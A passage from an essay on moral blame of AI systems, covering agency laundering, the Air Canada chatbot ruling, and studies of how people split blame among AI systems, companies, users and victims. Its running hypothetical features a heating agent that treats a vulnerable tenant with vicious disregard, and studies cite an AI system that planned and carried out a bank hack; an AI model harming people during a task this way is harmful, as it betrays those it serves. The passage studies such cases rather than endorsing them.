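An experiment could test which kind of blame people feel toward the heating agent, though not whether that blame is fitting. Researchers could describe the case to participants and vary whether the agent, the landlord or nobody acknowledges the wrong. Everyone would also read that engineers had fixed the fault, so that an apology could not reassure them about the future. Participants would then say how much contempt they felt for the agent and, separately, whether it still owed the family an admission. If they thought it no longer owed one after its own acknowledgement,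 but still did after identical words from the landlord, they would have wanted an answer from the agent itself.

### Does blaming the system let people off?

Altehenger and Menges take seriously the objection that blaming a system draws attention away from its designers or the company behind it. They reply that they defend only a reason to blame, which this danger can outweigh, and that sometimes no human is at fault. They add that blaming the system may be worthwhile even when someone else is the real culprit, for example if a victim needs support at once and the culprit is out of reach.

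Companies have a motive to encourage the confusion. Ungless and colleagues use the term "agency laundering" for distancing oneself from an outcome by attributing it to an algorithm. Their example is Air Canada, which tried to distance itself from its chatbot's output. The ruling held the airline as responsible for the accuracy of its chatbot as for that of its website.

Evidence is mixed on whether people blame a company less when its AI system seems humanlike, and some of the results depend on how researchers measure blame. Joo, in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024), had 180 people divide responsibility for incidents such as an AI system's labelling photographs of Black people as gorillas. The more of a mind they saw in the system, the more responsibility they gave it and the less they gave the company. In another study, Joo named an AI "Tony" and described it as a fun-loving guitarist.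 The company's share fell again, though the result was only just significant. But in both studies the shares had to add up to 100%, so giving more to the AI meant giving less to someone else. When Joo used a separate scale for each party, a humanlike description increased blame of the AI without significantly reducing blame of anyone else.

The arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, because Carro and Lagnado also used separate scales. When they described the bank-hacking system to some participants as two components, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out, the user's blame dropped from about 50 to 28, though the user had done nothing different. Kneer and Stuart found that people considered the farming company less reckless, and its conduct less wrong, when its robot was more sophisticated. Blame of the company also fell, but not quite by a statistically significant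 amount. These judgments may be sensible rather than scapegoating, since it is more careful to give the fertiliser to a robot that understands pollution than to one that doesn't.

Other results suggest that people who blame an AI still consider the developer's role. Carro and Lagnado told some participants that the system's developer had skipped security tests before releasing it. These participants judged the developer harshly, but they also judged the AI about as harshly as participants who hadn't been told, and they blamed the user less. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants often faulted the person using the AI for bad prompting or for not switching to another model, and some traced the whole problem to the programmer. *Hiding Behind Machines* mentions the danger that human operators will become scapegoats when the technology fails.

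Another concern is that a company's share of the fault can fall when jurors have to reassign the AI system's share. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, jurors learned after their first verdicts that the law does not let an AI system bear fault, and they divided the 100% again without it. One juror had first given 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The juror's new figures were 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user.

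In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73%), some of its share went to the victim or the user in this way. That overstates the shift, because it includes jurors who simply raised everyone's share in proportion. The victim or the user gained more than proportional scaling would give them in only 26 of 95 cases (27%). Even these cases don't show that blaming the AI protected the company, because every juror began with the AI as an option, and we would need to compare them with jurors who never had it. Jurors blamed the AI most often in the two stories where the company had helped to cause the harm, which we would not expect if they were mainly blaming the AI instead of the company.

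Juries have to divide fault because a victim should be compensated only once, but blame has no fixed total. If two people plan a robbery together, each can be wholly to blame, and catching the second does not make the first less guilty. What each deserves depends on what that person did, knew and cared about. So even if the heating agent shows a vicious disregard for the tenant, its developer may be as blameworthy as before for releasing it without testing how it treats vulnerable people. The agent's viciousness may even make the developer more blameworthy, just as hiring a brutal guard counts against a prison governor who could have discovered the brutality.

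Ordinary blame, unlike detached blame, also involves a demand on the agent. People who blame the developer and the landlord in the ordinary way demand that they recognise what they did. The developer and the landlord can do so, since they presumably grasp Morality well enough to know that tenants matter more than a heating bill. People can despise the machine and still make this demand of them.

People may still fail to keep both kinds of blame in mind, because anger and attention are limited even though blameworthiness is not. But ordinary blame of the agent carries an extra risk, because if the daughter demands an apology from it, the company can easily supply one, and she may feel that she has had her answer. If she only condemns the agent, she is still waiting for an answer from the people who can give one.
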